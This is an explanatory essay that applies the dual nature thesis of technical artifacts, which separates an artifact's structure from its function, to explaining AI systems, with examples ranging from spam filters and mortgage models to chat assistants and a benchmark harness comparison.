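# The dual nature of technological artifacts as a framework for explaining AI systems

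## What the dual nature of an artifact is

In the philosophy of technology, a technical artifact is an object that people make or adapt to serve a purpose. The dual nature thesis holds that a full description of such an object must include both its structure and its function. The structural description covers what the artifact consists of and how it works, and the functional description covers what it is for. Peter Kroes and Anthonie Meijers, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, set out the thesis in 2002 with ordinary engineered objects in mind, such as screwdrivers, spectrographs and skyscrapers. Researchers in computing education and explainable AI have since applied it to software and trained models because it gives them a way to check an explanation. For example, an explanation of a loan-scoring program is incomplete unless it covers both how the program computes the scores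 and what the bank wants them for.

### Two ways of describing the world

*The Dual Nature of Technical Artifacts* (Kroes and Meijers, 2002) begins with two ways people ordinarily think about the world. The physical way describes objects that act on one another through causes. The intentional way describes agents, mostly human beings, who represent the world to themselves and act in it. Philosophers use "intentional" to cover beliefs, wishes and plans as well as deliberate acts. Intentional description also applies to banks, armies and governments, which nobody can make sense of without mentioning what people want and believe. Kroes and Meijers argue that it applies to artifacts such as screwdrivers too.

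Philosophers of mind already had trouble combining physical and intentional descriptions. A full physical account of the brain seems to leave nothing for beliefs and wishes to explain, so one of the two descriptions looks superfluous. Artifacts raise a different problem, because both descriptions are indispensable and we have to explain how they fit together.

A physical description of an artifact is incomplete because it leaves out the artifact's function. According to *Technological Explanations* (Kroes 1998), the language of modern physics has no place for functions, goals or intentions. The best evidence for this is that an artifact can perform its function well or badly. *Technical Functions as Dispositions* (Kroes 2001) compares a car with an oxygen molecule. A car can be good or bad, but "a bad oxygen molecule" makes no sense, since there is nothing that an oxygen molecule is supposed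 to do. Physics has no concept of what a thing is supposed to do, so that concept must come from the intentional description of the artifact. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels 2023), which addresses whether technology is morally neutral, also concludes that a purely physical vocabulary cannot characterise artifacts as artifacts.

The intentional description is also insufficient. If functions existed only in the minds of designers and users, wanting an object to have a function would be enough to give it one. Kroes and Meijers reply that a physical structure must realise the function and be adequate to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Philosophy of Technology* gives the example of perpetual motion machines. Inventors have repeatedly tried to build them, with clear intentions, but no such kind of artifact exists. Similarly, a knife must cut acceptably well. This dependence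 on a suitable structure also seems to distinguish tools from codes of law and universities, which people make but which are not physical objects. Kroes and Meijers left open how much physical realisation matters for such social objects, and they placed computer programs somewhere between tools and social objects.

Their 2002 text announces a research programme and calls the question of exactly how the two descriptions fit together "still a problem".

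### Two descriptions of a screwdriver

A flat screwdriver, one of Kroes's examples from 1998, is simple enough to describe both ways in full. Structurally, it is a steel rod, 150 mm long and 6 mm thick, that narrows at one end to a wedge 6 mm wide and 1 mm deep. The other end sits in a ribbed plastic cylinder 30 mm across. When a force turns the cylinder, the rod turns with it. The cylinder's surface is 15 mm from the axis and the wedge's corners are 3 mm from it, so the two corners together press on whatever resists them with five times the force applied at the cylinder's surface.

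Describing an artifact without mentioning its function takes some care, because everyday nouns such as "handle", "blade" and "screwdriver" imply a function. Kroes pointed out in 2001 that calling something a pen already attributes a function to it.

The functional description is much shorter: a thing for tightening and loosening slotted screws by hand. It leaves out the steel, the wedge and the factor of five, so nobody could manufacture a screwdriver from it. Kroes calls this kind of description a black box because it specifies something that turns screws, whatever that may be. The structural description is also a black box, with respect to function, because it leaves out the screws and the hands. A reader who had only the measurements could not tell whether the rod was for driving screws, prising lids off paint tins or chipping plaster.

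Kroes's 2001 paper turns this into the logical claim that nobody can deduce an object's function from a complete physical description of it, or its structure from its function. Engineers can realise one function in different structures, and one structure can serve different functions. Winkelnkemper, Höper and Schulte (2024), in *ARIadne*, illustrate the point with a thought experiment in which aliens find the objects left behind after humanity has vanished. The aliens could measure every object, but without knowledge of human bodies, needs and tastes they could not determine what many of them were for.

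People can often guess an artifact's function correctly, so the story supports only the narrower claim that function cannot be deduced from structure alone. Archaeologists do recover the function of stone tools from their shape, as Kroes granted in 1998. But they do so by forming a hypothesis about what early humans needed to do and checking it against the stone. That hypothesis relies on information from outside the stone, which the aliens lack.

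Now suppose that years of use have rounded the corners of the wedge. A new structural description would record the curvature and correctly predict that when somebody twists the rod in a slot, the wedge will ride up the wall and slip out. The steel obeys the same mechanics as before, and nothing in the physical description counts as a fault. We can say that the rod works badly only if we add that it is for turning screws and therefore ought to stay in the slot. If it were for levering open paint tins instead, the same rod would work as well as it ever did.

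According to the Stanford entry, philosophers widely hold that malfunction can be defined only as a mismatch between what a thing does and what somebody intended it to do. Theories of function differ on whether the designer's or the user's intention counts. A thing's structure still affects how far it can fail and still be the same kind of thing. Kroes (2012), in the chapter *Technical artefacts*, discusses a telephone with a loose wire, which is plausibly still a telephone, and one that somebody has smashed to pieces, which plausibly is not. He adds that a sharp line between the cases will be hard to draw.

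### Architecture and Relevance

Researchers at Paderborn University in Germany, who study how to teach computing, renamed the two sides and changed one of them. They call the structural side architecture, which Winkelnkemper and his co-authors define as how an artifact is physically constructed and how it works internally. An instant messenger's architecture includes the servers, the data structures that hold messages and contact lists, and the algorithms that encrypt and send a message. The definition includes algorithms, which may sound too abstract to be part of a structure, because a working device always implements them physically.

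The other side, relevance, is broader than function. It includes what the artifact is for, the goals people pursue with it, the purposes and values they ascribe to it, and the laws, rules and associations related to it. Winkelnkemper and colleagues drop the older term "function" because it already has too many meanings in computing, because people often dispute whether some aspect of an artifact counts as a function, and because much of what matters about a digital product lies outside its function. They give the example of privacy. A messenger's function is to send messages, not to provide privacy, but people may choose a messenger because they want privacy, and that demand can lead developers to add encryption. They credit the underlying criticism to the philosopher Krist Vaesen, who objected in 2011 that the Delft programme focused too narrowly on function.

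The thesis includes function because it supports the judgement that a thing works well or badly, but not everything under the wider term Relevance does that. One of the Paderborn examples is that messengers have changed manners, so that many people now expect friends to answer quickly. This is part of the social significance of messengers, but a messenger that left its users as patient as before would not be malfunctioning, because nobody built it to make them impatient. Somebody who explains an AI system in terms of Relevance therefore needs to distinguish what the system is supposed to do, and can fail to do, from what else it means for people, which they may welcome or resent for other reasons.

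Usage also varies from study to study. *Why robots should be technical* (Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues, 2020) defines a robot's Relevance as the function a user can observe from outside, such as driving around by itself or obeying spoken commands. *Adding Why to What?* (Terfloth, Schaffer and colleagues, 2023) describes Relevance roughly as why and what an artifact and its components are for. *Bridging the Dual Nature* (Terfloth, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) adopts the wide definition, which includes values and societal significance and which it says deliberately extends narrow notions of function. A finding about Relevance in the 2020 robot study therefore concerns a narrower concept than Relevance in the 2026 paper. The definition of Architecture has varied less, though *Explainers' Mental Representations of Explainees' Needs in Everyday Explanations* (2024) describes it as an artifact's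 observable features, from its mechanisms to its structure, which fits a board game better than a program whose workings are hidden.

### What a machine-learning model is

Ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote, whereas a machine-learning model follows a rule that emerged from examples. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (Ratti, 2025) names the main components, which can be illustrated by a bank that wants help with mortgage applications. The bank collects a training sample of old applications and records of who repaid. A program called the training engine then takes a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It computes the formula's answers for some of the old applications, compares them with the records, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times. When training ends, the weights stay fixed, and the result is the learned model.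 The model takes a new application and returns a number, such as an estimated chance of default. The language models behind chat assistants are made by the same basic procedure, with text as the sample and billions of weights.

Ratti also distinguishes the task of such a system from its goal. The task is the output itself, here a classification or a prediction. The goal is the real-world effect that the output contributes to, here the approval of mortgages, and it lies outside the learned model.

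The learned model is a function in the mathematical sense, a mapping from inputs to outputs, which has nothing to do with purpose. In his 2012 chapter, Kroes distinguishes this from a technical function, which contains an "ought" that a mathematical function lacks, because the artifact is supposed to turn the input into the desired output. Suppose the mortgage model assigns a 90 per cent chance of default to an applicant who would in fact have repaid. The model has still computed its mapping correctly. Whether the answer counts as a failure depends on what the bank wants the number for and how often it can tolerate such misses, just as the judgment of the rounded screwdriver depended on the screws.

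The two descriptions of a trained model are unusually far apart. An engineer can print out every weight without finding a reason that a loan officer would recognise. This is partly because of how people build these models. Termine, Ratti and Facchini argue in *Machine learning and theory-ladenness* that model-building in the sciences is mostly indifferent to a field's theories, though they allow that a model still depends on theory in a weak sense. The same seems to hold in banking, where people can train a model to predict defaults without a theory of why borrowers default.

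Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to make the outputs of such systems understandable to people. A typical method lists which entries in an application raised the score and which lowered it. Terfloth and colleagues describe the aim as enabling laypeople to understand, trust and manage AI systems, and they cite the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires a meaningful account of the logic behind automated decisions. They also criticize experts for often designing explanations around their own notion of what an explanation is. In terms of the dual nature, a list of influential entries belongs to Architecture. How serious the decision is for the applicant and what follows from a recommendation belong to Relevance, and a system can supply the list without explaining either.

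### How the idea reached AI

Kroes had published the main elements by 1998, and in 1999 he and his Delft colleagues wrote the plan for a research programme, which the Netherlands Organisation for Scientific Research financed. The 2002 paper presented the programme to other philosophers. The programme had four projects, two on how function relates to physical structure and two on how function relates to the intentions of designers and users. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards Kroes's book *Technical Artefacts* (2012) as the most mature formulation. In it, Kroes calls artifacts hybrid objects that combine physical and intentional features, and argues that their dual nature gives them inherent moral significance.

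The thesis spread from Delft by two routes, one of which was school education. Carsten Schulte and Lea Budde's *A Framework for Computing Education* (2018) focuses on what young people need to learn about computing, rather than on the nature of the discipline, as earlier frameworks did. Hindemith and colleagues, who worked at Bielefeld University and the Honda Research Institute, applied that paper's distinction between Architecture and Relevance to robots because users who imagine that a robot hears and learns as a person does will misread its errors.

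Researchers in Paderborn and Bielefeld then worked together on a project that ran from July 2021 to December 2025, funded by the German Research Foundation. It is listed on the page of Paderborn University's *TRR 318*, a research centre on explanation. Psychologists, linguists and specialists in computing education recorded people explaining things to one another, and looked at when the explainers spoke about Architecture and when about Relevance. They planned to study explanations of a board game first and of digital artifacts later. The studies of 2023 and 2026 both used the board game, *Quarto!*, so their conclusions about AI are based on explanations of a game.

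The other route was through philosophy, where Ratti changed the account of structure. Kroes had stressed the material nature of an artifact's components. Ratti keeps the distinction between structure and function but focuses on what he calls virtual components, such as data sets and algorithms. He also includes in the structure the procedures and standards that practitioners follow. He presents this as a crude rendering of a complex thesis and uses it to sort the literature on AI ethics by whether an author looks at what a system is for or how its makers put it together.

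Other papers followed within about a year. *Technological Understanding* (2025) defines a technological artifact by its intentional and physical aspects to explain what understanding one requires. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) treats the dual nature as the common view of artifacts and builds an account of AI systems on it. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) addresses when two AI systems count as the same system under the European AI Act. It borrows its answer from the philosophers Massimiliano Carrara and Pieter Vermaas, who tied an artifact's identity to its function and its way of working, and asserts that their strategy transfers "quite naturally" to AI systems. Kroes and Meijers were more hesitant about software in 2002, when they found that computer programs resemble screwdrivers in some respects and codes of law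 in others.

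## Stating what an AI system is for

One line is enough to state a screwdriver's function because almost everyone who uses one wants the same thing from it, but an AI system often serves people who want different things. The company that sells an email filter, the university that installs it and the lecturer who misses a message may all judge it differently, so "It filters email" is not enough to determine whether the filter has done its job. A fuller functional description states whose purpose the system serves, what its task is, which goal the task serves, how people should use the system, and what counts as doing the task well.

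### Writing the description

A purpose always belongs to somebody, so a description of what an AI system is for begins by naming whose purpose it is. For the spam filter on a university's mail server, this is the university's IT department, which chose the filter. The lecturers' and the seller's purposes can each be described separately.

The task is what the system itself puts out. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* suggests a formula for stating it: the system predicts, recognises or generates X using Y. The filter predicts whether a message is spam, using its text, sender and links. Filling in X and Y stops a writer from being too vague. If "prediction" alone were a function, medical risk scores, matchmaking algorithms and military targeting software would all have the same function. The paper compares this to grouping chairs and tables together as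 four-legged objects that support other things. Adding the type of model to the formula, which the paper also allows, would be a mistake in an explanation, because the type of model belongs to the structural description and the department could change it without changing what the filter is for.

The goal is what the department wants the predictions for, which is that people find the messages they need in their inboxes. A filter can do its task perfectly and still fail to achieve this goal, for instance if the mail program doesn't use its predictions.

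The use plan comes next, a notion from the Dutch philosophers Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas. Their *Produced to Use* (2009) defines it as a series of considered actions that are taken to reach a goal and involve handling objects. Their example is making coffee, which includes pouring water into the pot and filling the filter with grounds. For the spam filter, the plan is to leave it switched on, read the inbox, look through the junk folder once a week and report any mistakes. If nobody tells the staff about the junk folder, they will lose some of their messages for good, even though the filter and its error rate are the same.

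The last point is the standard. The trustworthiness paper describes standards as "contracts", commitments that designers specify and then check, such as keeping accuracy above 90 per cent. Accuracy alone would be a poor standard for a spam filter. If 100 of every 1,000 messages are spam, a filter that never blocks anything is right 90 per cent of the time. The department needs separate figures for the spam the filter catches and the wanted mail it blocks. Standards also depend on the setting. Doctors in intensive care need a detailed explanation of a prediction far more than people reading a junk folder do. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* likewise allows that systems with the same technical function may be subject to different norms in different social settings.

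According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on technology, engineers have to translate customers' wishes into functional requirements because customers usually focus on one or two features and cannot spell out the rest. An IT department that wants a spam filter will probably ask for less spam and forget to mention lost mail. It helps to ask which mistake would make the department switch the filter off. A user who complains about a lost message is assuming some standard for the filter, even though some critics doubt that a trained model can meet a specification at all.

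A finished description might read: "The IT department uses the filter to predict which incoming messages are spam, so that staff and students can find the messages they need. Users leave it on, check the junk folder weekly and report mistakes. It works well if it catches 95 of every 100 spam messages and blocks at most one wanted message in 1,000."

### One task, conflicting goals

Ratti's distinction between task and goal helps to show whether an objection concerns a system's output or its goal. A mortgage system may exclude people on unlawful grounds, which is a problem with its output. Other systems produce the output their makers wanted, but people object to the goal. Ratti's example is the European AI Act, which prohibits systems whose goals carry unacceptable risks.

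Nobody can infer an AI system's goal from its task alone. Suppose a mortgage model gives an applicant a 30 per cent chance of default. A bank earns 10,000 euros if the borrower repays and loses 40,000 if the borrower defaults. It breaks even when the chance of default is 20 per cent, because an 80 per cent chance of gaining 10,000 then balances a 20 per cent chance of losing 40,000. The bank therefore turns the applicant down. A public lender that wants more families to own homes has a state guarantee, which cuts its loss on a default to 15,000 euros. Its break-even point is 40 per cent, so it approves the loan. A lender that relies on penalty fees may look for applicants who are likely to fall behind.

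All three lenders can use the same model and get the same number, but they disagree about how to use that number and which errors are serious. If the model rates a reliable family as risky, the public lender has failed at its purpose, while the bank has only missed some business. Whether the model works well therefore depends on which lender is using it. The same kind of conflict can arise within one bank, where the sales department wants more loans and the risk department wants fewer defaults.

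### Where functions come from

So far the description has relied on what people say they want, and philosophers disagree about whether that is enough to give an artifact a function. In *Theories of Technical Functions*, Houkes and Vermaas sort theories of artifact function into combinations of three simple accounts, which base functions on intentions, causal roles or a history of selection. They judge a theory by whether it separates an artifact's proper function from its accidental features, leaves room for malfunction, relates the function to the artifact's physical make-up, and allows for artifacts with radically new functions.

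The intentional account holds that an artifact is for whatever its maker meant it to do. To learn what a microwave oven is for, you ask the engineers. The account handles new inventions easily, since a designer can have a purpose in mind before anything works. But intentions alone are not enough, as the perpetual motion machines showed. De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, imagines a mad designer who builds a "spacecraft" out of matchsticks.

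Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, objects that many artifacts began as accidents. Teflon, for example, came from a failed attempt to make a refrigerant. So the original intention need not determine the function, although a defender can reply that somebody later intended Teflon for its new use. Eaton also argues that only something like magic could put a maker's goals inside an inanimate object. That objection is weaker, because a function doesn't have to be inside the object. De Ridder regards functions as relational, in that artifacts acquire them in a context of plans, users and designers.

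Defining an artifact's function by its user's intentions instead of its maker's creates another difficulty. People use plates as saucers for potted plants and screwdrivers to open paint tins. If every use created a function, there would be no distinction between a thing's proper function and what somebody happens to do with it.

On the causal-role account, a part's function is what it contributes to a larger system. The account comes from the American philosopher Robert Cummins, who in *Functional Analysis* questioned the common assumption that stating a thing's function explains why the thing is there. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* summarises his approach as explaining a system's complex capacities by the simpler capacities of its parts. The spam filter has its function because of what it does within the mail system. This account suits engineers and keeps function close to structure,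 but it counts too many effects as functions. *Rethinking Biological Functions* points out that the heart generates pressure waves as well as pumping blood, and on a causal-role account both are functions. The account also has difficulty explaining malfunction, because a filter that no longer catches anything no longer plays its role and so seems to have no function to fail at. The philosopher Ruth Millikan, in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, presses this objection against every account that ignores history.

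Eaton's own account is based on selection. As *Properness and Pluralism in Functional Beauty* (2024) explains it, an item has a proper function if similar predecessors did something that led to the reproduction of such items. Hearts, for example, exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood. Eaton applies this idea to artifacts, which makers and buyers select. If a company keeps and copies the versions of its filter that caught spam, a copy that catches none is still for catching spam. Functions can change as people start to select for something else.

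Prototypes are a problem for Millikan's account of function because they have no predecessors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Artifact*, Millikan answers that a new device can derive its function from the intention to produce it, which makes function depend on intentions again. The entry also discusses fertility talismans. People have reproduced them for generations and their purpose seems obvious, but no talisman has ever worked, so successful performance cannot explain why people kept making them.

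None of these accounts covers every case, and Millikan calls argument over the one correct analysis of function "quite pointless". Her two notions, proper functions and what she calls Cummins functions, are for answering different questions. Someone explaining an AI system can therefore use a causal role to say what a component does, and a history to say why a company kept one version and dropped another. Some philosophers add that communities, rather than individual makers or users, determine functions.

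### The ICE theory applied to the spam filter

Houkes and Vermaas combine the three accounts in their ICE theory, whose letters stand for intention, causal role and evolution. The theory states when a person is justified in ascribing a function to an artifact, always relative to a use plan and a body of evidence, which they call an "account". An administrator at the university must meet three conditions to be justified in saying that the filter is for separating spam from wanted mail.

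The I condition requires her to believe that the filter can separate spam from wanted mail when people use it according to the plan. She must also believe that if the plan succeeds and people find the messages they need, this is partly because the filter can separate the two. The first belief can be true while the second is false. For example, if another filter removes all the spam before it reaches the university's filter, the university's filter may still be able to separate spam from wanted mail but contribute nothing to the plan's success.

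The C condition requires her to be able to justify both beliefs. De Ridder explains that different people can have different kinds of evidence. A new user can rely on somebody's word or the label on the box, whereas an engineer will typically have scientific explanations and prototype test results. The administrator might support the belief about capacity by running the filter on last month's mail and comparing its results with the judgments of human readers. To support the belief about its contribution, she could switch the filter off for a few volunteers and see what happens to their inboxes. A lecturer who has seen none of this evidence can still satisfy the condition by trusting the IT department. The matchstick spacecraft fails the condition because nobody could justify the belief that it can fly.

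The E condition concerns how the plan reached people. In the 2004 version, which De Ridder quotes, the people who developed the plan must have deliberately selected the artifact for the capacity and communicated the plan to others. In the 2009 version, the person ascribing the function must either have passed on the plan and vouched for the beliefs, or have received the plan and been told that its designer holds them. The administrator received the plan from the seller and passed it on to the staff, so she meets the condition.

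This condition separates functions from side effects. A car transports people and also makes noise, but no designer has selected cars for their noise and told drivers how to use it. Suppose the spam filter happens to give higher scores to messages in Portuguese. Somebody could use the scores to sort mail by language, but that alone does not make sorting by language a function of the filter. If a librarian then tests the idea, finds that it works and circulates instructions, sorting by language becomes a function of the filter relative to her plan.

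De Ridder noticed a gap in how the theory treats broken artifacts. Someone who knows that a practical joker has removed the microphone from his telephone no longer believes that it can transmit his voice, so by the I condition he may no longer say that this is its function. De Ridder therefore requires only the belief that the artifact has *or should have* the capacity. For artifacts that wear out, he adds, it is enough to know that they once had it. A spam filter differs slightly from these, since it can become outdated without any change in its weights, because senders of spam have changed their wording. The administrator can still appeal to what the designers said the filter should be able to do.

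She can meet all of the conditions without knowing how the filter works. De Ridder insists that justifying a claim about an artifact's function is a separate project from explaining how the artifact performs it, so a loan officer can be right about what a mortgage model is for without having seen any of its weights. But email users have no use plan for components such as the part of the filter that splits a message into words. For these components, *Engineering, science and biology* describes a second kind of ascription in the ICE theory, a functional role that rests on an analysis of the artifact and doesn't require a use plan.

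### What a chat assistant is for

A spam filter has one obvious task, but the language model behind a chat assistant is not limited to one. *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (2025) explains why with an example. If a user gives the model the words "The Italian translation of 'The cats saw the dogs.' is:", it can continue the text correctly only by translating the sentence. In principle, a user can get the model to do any task by finding the right opening words.

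Suppose an electricity supplier rents such a model from a developer and uses it to run an assistant on its website, where a customer asks why her bill has doubled. The five points apply differently to the developer, the supplier and the customer.

| Whose purpose | Task | Goal | Use plan | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Generate replies to almost any written request | People and firms get their work done | Type a request, read the reply, ask again if needed | Good results across many kinds of request |
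| Electricity supplier | Answer questions about bills and tariffs | Fewer calls to the help line | Put the assistant ahead of the phone number and pass hard cases to staff | Correct tariffs, few cases passed on |
| Customer | Explain this bill | Get her money back if the supplier overcharged her | Paste in the bill, ask, act on the answer | Right about this bill, including any refund |

If the supplier did overcharge the customer, an assistant that reassures her but never mentions a refund may save the supplier a call while failing her completely. The developer's tests might not detect this failure.

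The developer presumably also wants to make money, which the table omits. Houkes and Vermaas discuss mobile phones that a company produced to enlarge its market share, but deny that this makes the phones "market-share-enlargers". Their concept of a use plan explains why, since the developer gives nobody a plan for using the assistant to enlarge the developer's market share, but may well tell the supplier how to use it to reduce calls.

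The assistant may have no single function. Houkes and Vermaas said that phones and electronic organisers play a role in many definite use plans "or none clearly". *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) goes further and denies that language models are "general purpose" in any meaningful way. They produce some response to every prompt, but judging whether it is useful requires knowing the context. The paper also objects that many outputs are commonplaces or fabrications. That objection might not apply to better models, but the point about context would still hold, because even an excellent answer is excellent only for some purpose.

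A system without a definite function is difficult to evaluate. *LLMs as Function Approximators* (2024) describes how researchers with early access to GPT-4 in 2023 responded to its apparent generality. They set aside the accepted practice of testing systems on carefully designed sets of tasks and looked, rather unsystematically, for tricks it could do. Still, if the assistant had no function at all, it could not malfunction, even by answering every customer with gibberish, and that seems wrong.

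A very general function would solve that problem. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) collects published definitions, many of which say that an AI model is for inference, prediction or pattern recognition. Such a function covers everyone in the table and stays the same as people find new uses. Under it, a system that produces nothing has failed, but few other faults count as failures, since a wrong tariff is as much an inference as a right one. "Giving helpful answers to written requests" is better, but the standard then depends entirely on the word "helpful", and the supplier and the customer mean different things by it.

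The remaining option is to ascribe one function for each use plan. Houkes and Vermaas treat aspirin this way. Its function is to relieve pain under a plan of occasional high doses and to prevent blood clots under a plan of daily low doses. Each plan has its own goal, which gives a doctor something definite to check. For the assistant, this approach also identifies who is responsible for what. Houkes and Vermaas understand designing primarily as constructing and communicating a use plan, so the electricity supplier is a designer even though it has never trained a model. Under the C condition, it needs evidence that the assistant can answer questions about its own tariffs. The developer's general test results are not enough, and *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* warns that the logic of prompting does not guarantee good performance on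 general tasks.

The obvious drawback is that there are many plans, and it is unclear when two of them differ. Houkes and Vermaas wonder whether dunking a tea bag in a cup and leaving it to draw in a pot are different enough to make the tea bags different artifacts. They reduce the number of plans by giving priority to proper use, which means carrying out a plan that is socially established, typically because recognised designers made and communicated it. The E condition removes further candidates. A customer who gets the supplier's assistant to write a birthday poem and tells nobody has not given it a function, although she has found something it can do.

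Stating one function for each use plan is the most useful way to explain a particular assistant to somebody, because it is the only option that supplies a standard for judging the answers that person will receive. The general function can serve as an introduction. The claim that there is no single function is most plausible for the bare model, before any company has built a service on it or told anyone how to use it.

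### Mistaking the training objective or the maker's purpose for the function

A training objective is the quantity that training improves, such as the accuracy with which a language model predicts the next piece of text. It is part of how developers made the model, but people sometimes conclude that predicting text is also what a chat assistant is for. Developers adapted language models into commercial assistants because people wanted answers, and predicting text was a means of providing them. Similarly, the bank in the mortgage example cares about low error on old applications only as a sign that the model will do well on new ones.

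Someone who favours the selection account could defend the mistaken view that a language model is for predicting text. Training keeps the changes to the weights that reduce prediction error, so perhaps the weights are there *because* they predict text. But training repeatedly adjusts one set of weights, which is not obviously the same as reproducing successful predecessors. Companies also select among finished models when they decide which to release and keep running, and that decision depends on whether people find the answers useful.

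Describing a system's training instead of its purpose is an error that is easy to recognise once the five points are written down. The description names no person who wants the result, and its standard of success is a figure that only the developers see. Another sign is that an assistant could fully meet that standard by predicting text very well, even if it gave its users useless answers.

The other common error is to report only the maker's purpose, even though users' intentions may conflict with it. The error is tempting because makers publish their purposes, and it has some legal support because European law attaches duties to the provider's "intended purpose". The Stanford entry on technology lists three ways to deal with conflicting intentions: accept several functions, rank the intentions, or call the designer's the proper function and the user's an accidental one. It adds that an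 accidental use can become so common that people forget the original function. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), which applies theories of artifacts to law, notes that even philosophers who more or less equate proper function with the designer's purpose accept that use can eventually replace that purpose.

*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) suggests that an AI system's purpose could depend on things besides its designers' intentions, such as whatever keeps the system in existence, or the goal of the people and the system taken together. The book leaves open which is right. A simpler check for a writer is to ask some users what they last used the system for. If the electricity supplier's customers mostly want to dispute their bills, and the description mentions only "instant support around the clock", the description needs another row in the table.

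## Describing how an AI system is built

The university's functional description of its spam filter would apply equally to a filter that follows handwritten rules, so the structural description has to explain what the filter consists of and how its parts classify a message. A workable order is to describe the learned model and the components that produced it, add everything else that affects the outputs, and then decide how much detail each part needs.

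### The three components

Someone explaining how an AI system is built needs different facts about the training sample, the training engine and the learned model. Ratti adopts these three components from Termine and colleagues.

Each example in the training sample consists of features, numbers that encode measurable properties. For an email, the features might include the number of links and the number of earlier messages from the same sender. Developers can construct features by hand or have an algorithm do it, as they mostly do in large deep-learning systems. Unlike hand-built features, those built by an algorithm often have no name that an explainer can use. The description should also state where the messages came from and who marked them as spam. If they all came from one company's mail server, the sample may contain no student newsletters, which would help explain the filter's mistakes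 with newsletters.

The training engine reduces a measure of error called a loss function. A common one is the squared difference between the system's answer and the recorded answer, averaged over the sample. Suppose a toy spam filter multiplies a single feature, the number of links in a message, by a single weight to get a score, where 1 stands for spam. With the weight at 0.1, a message with two links scores 0.2. The recorded answer is 1, so the squared error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The slope of the error with respect to the weight is 2 × (0.2 − 1) × 2 = −3.2, and the minus sign means that the error falls as the weight rises. The engine therefore raises the weight by a small fraction of the slope's size, say 0.05 × 3.2 = 0.16, which brings it to 0.26. The message now scores 0.52, and the squared error falls to about 0.23. Real engines repeat this step, called gradient descent, for huge numbers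 of weights and examples.

The resulting learned model is a curve that relates features to predictions. For the toy filter, it is the straight line "score = 0.26 × links", which is easy to draw. Termine and colleagues give the similar example of a line that relates age to cancer risk. Modern models have far too many features to be drawn, and they combine them in ways that no weighted sum can express, so a short equation can't describe them either. Most of the difficulty of describing an AI system's structure comes from this third component.

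### The parts around the model

A learned model cannot filter spam on its own. Other code must turn each incoming message into features and move the message to the junk folder if the model's score passes a threshold. The administrator may also have added a list of senders whose mail always gets through. All of this runs on a server, which may be too slow to check large attachments.

The electricity supplier's chat assistant has more of these parts. The supplier wrote instructions, which the code places before every customer's question. The assistant also has a tool that looks up tariffs, a filter that blocks certain replies, and code that determines how much of the earlier conversation the model receives. If the assistant quotes last year's price, the cause may be an old tariff table, which studying the weights would not reveal.

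To decide what to include, the explainer can ask whether changing a part would change the outputs the listener cares about. The explainer would then include the tariff table but not the brand of the server's power supply.

### The same model with two harnesses

A benchmark result from September 2026 shows how much can depend on the parts around the model. The benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player must work out both the rules and the aim. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, connects a model to the games through a harness, code that sends the state of the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game.

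ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that uses OpenAI's own context management. Context management determines which earlier material the model receives with each new request. With the standard harness, the model can carry forward notes it selects. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

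The two headline scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons. With one harness, the model scored 62.7 per cent at the maximum setting and 17.5 per cent at the low setting. With the other, it scored 98.6 and 98.0 per cent. The setting made a large difference with only one harness, so describing its effect requires naming the harness.

OpenAI had already explained the likely mechanism for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and summarised the oldest messages instead of dropping them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per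 cent. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the foundation's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

Astra's two scores serve different purposes, and neither is the "real" one. The foundation uses a minimal harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, while the second harness shows what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. Reporting a score without naming the harness can mislead readers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the lower figure came from the minimal harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7 per cent on that harness and Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW admits that its own coverage made the same mistake.

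ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third arrangement, in which the model could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program for navigation, another for combat and a third for the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. A structural description of that system would have to include the programs Astra wrote during the run.

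An explainer should specify which object they are describing. "GPT-6 Astra" names a model, but the system that scored 62.7 per cent was that model with a particular harness and reasoning setting.

### Choosing the level of detail

Once the system's boundary is fixed, the explainer has to choose how much detail to give about what is inside it. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) distinguishes three things people may want to know about a complex program: its algorithm, how the code realises that algorithm, and what happened in a particular run. This scheme is related to the levels of description that David Marr proposed for vision.

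Knowledge of the algorithm means knowing the general rules that turn inputs into outputs. Creel calls this "functional transparency", an awkward name here because it doesn't refer to what the program is for. Machine learning involves at least two algorithms, one that guides the training and one that results from it. The toy filter above shows the core of the training algorithm. Developers understand that algorithm very well, but they usually can't state the one it produces.

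Knowing an algorithm is different from knowing its code, since programmers can implement one algorithm in many different programs. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, computed the same model with two standard software packages and compared the results. The comparison exposed coding errors that other cosmologists had not known about. Knowing the algorithm would not have revealed these errors, because the algorithm itself was correct.

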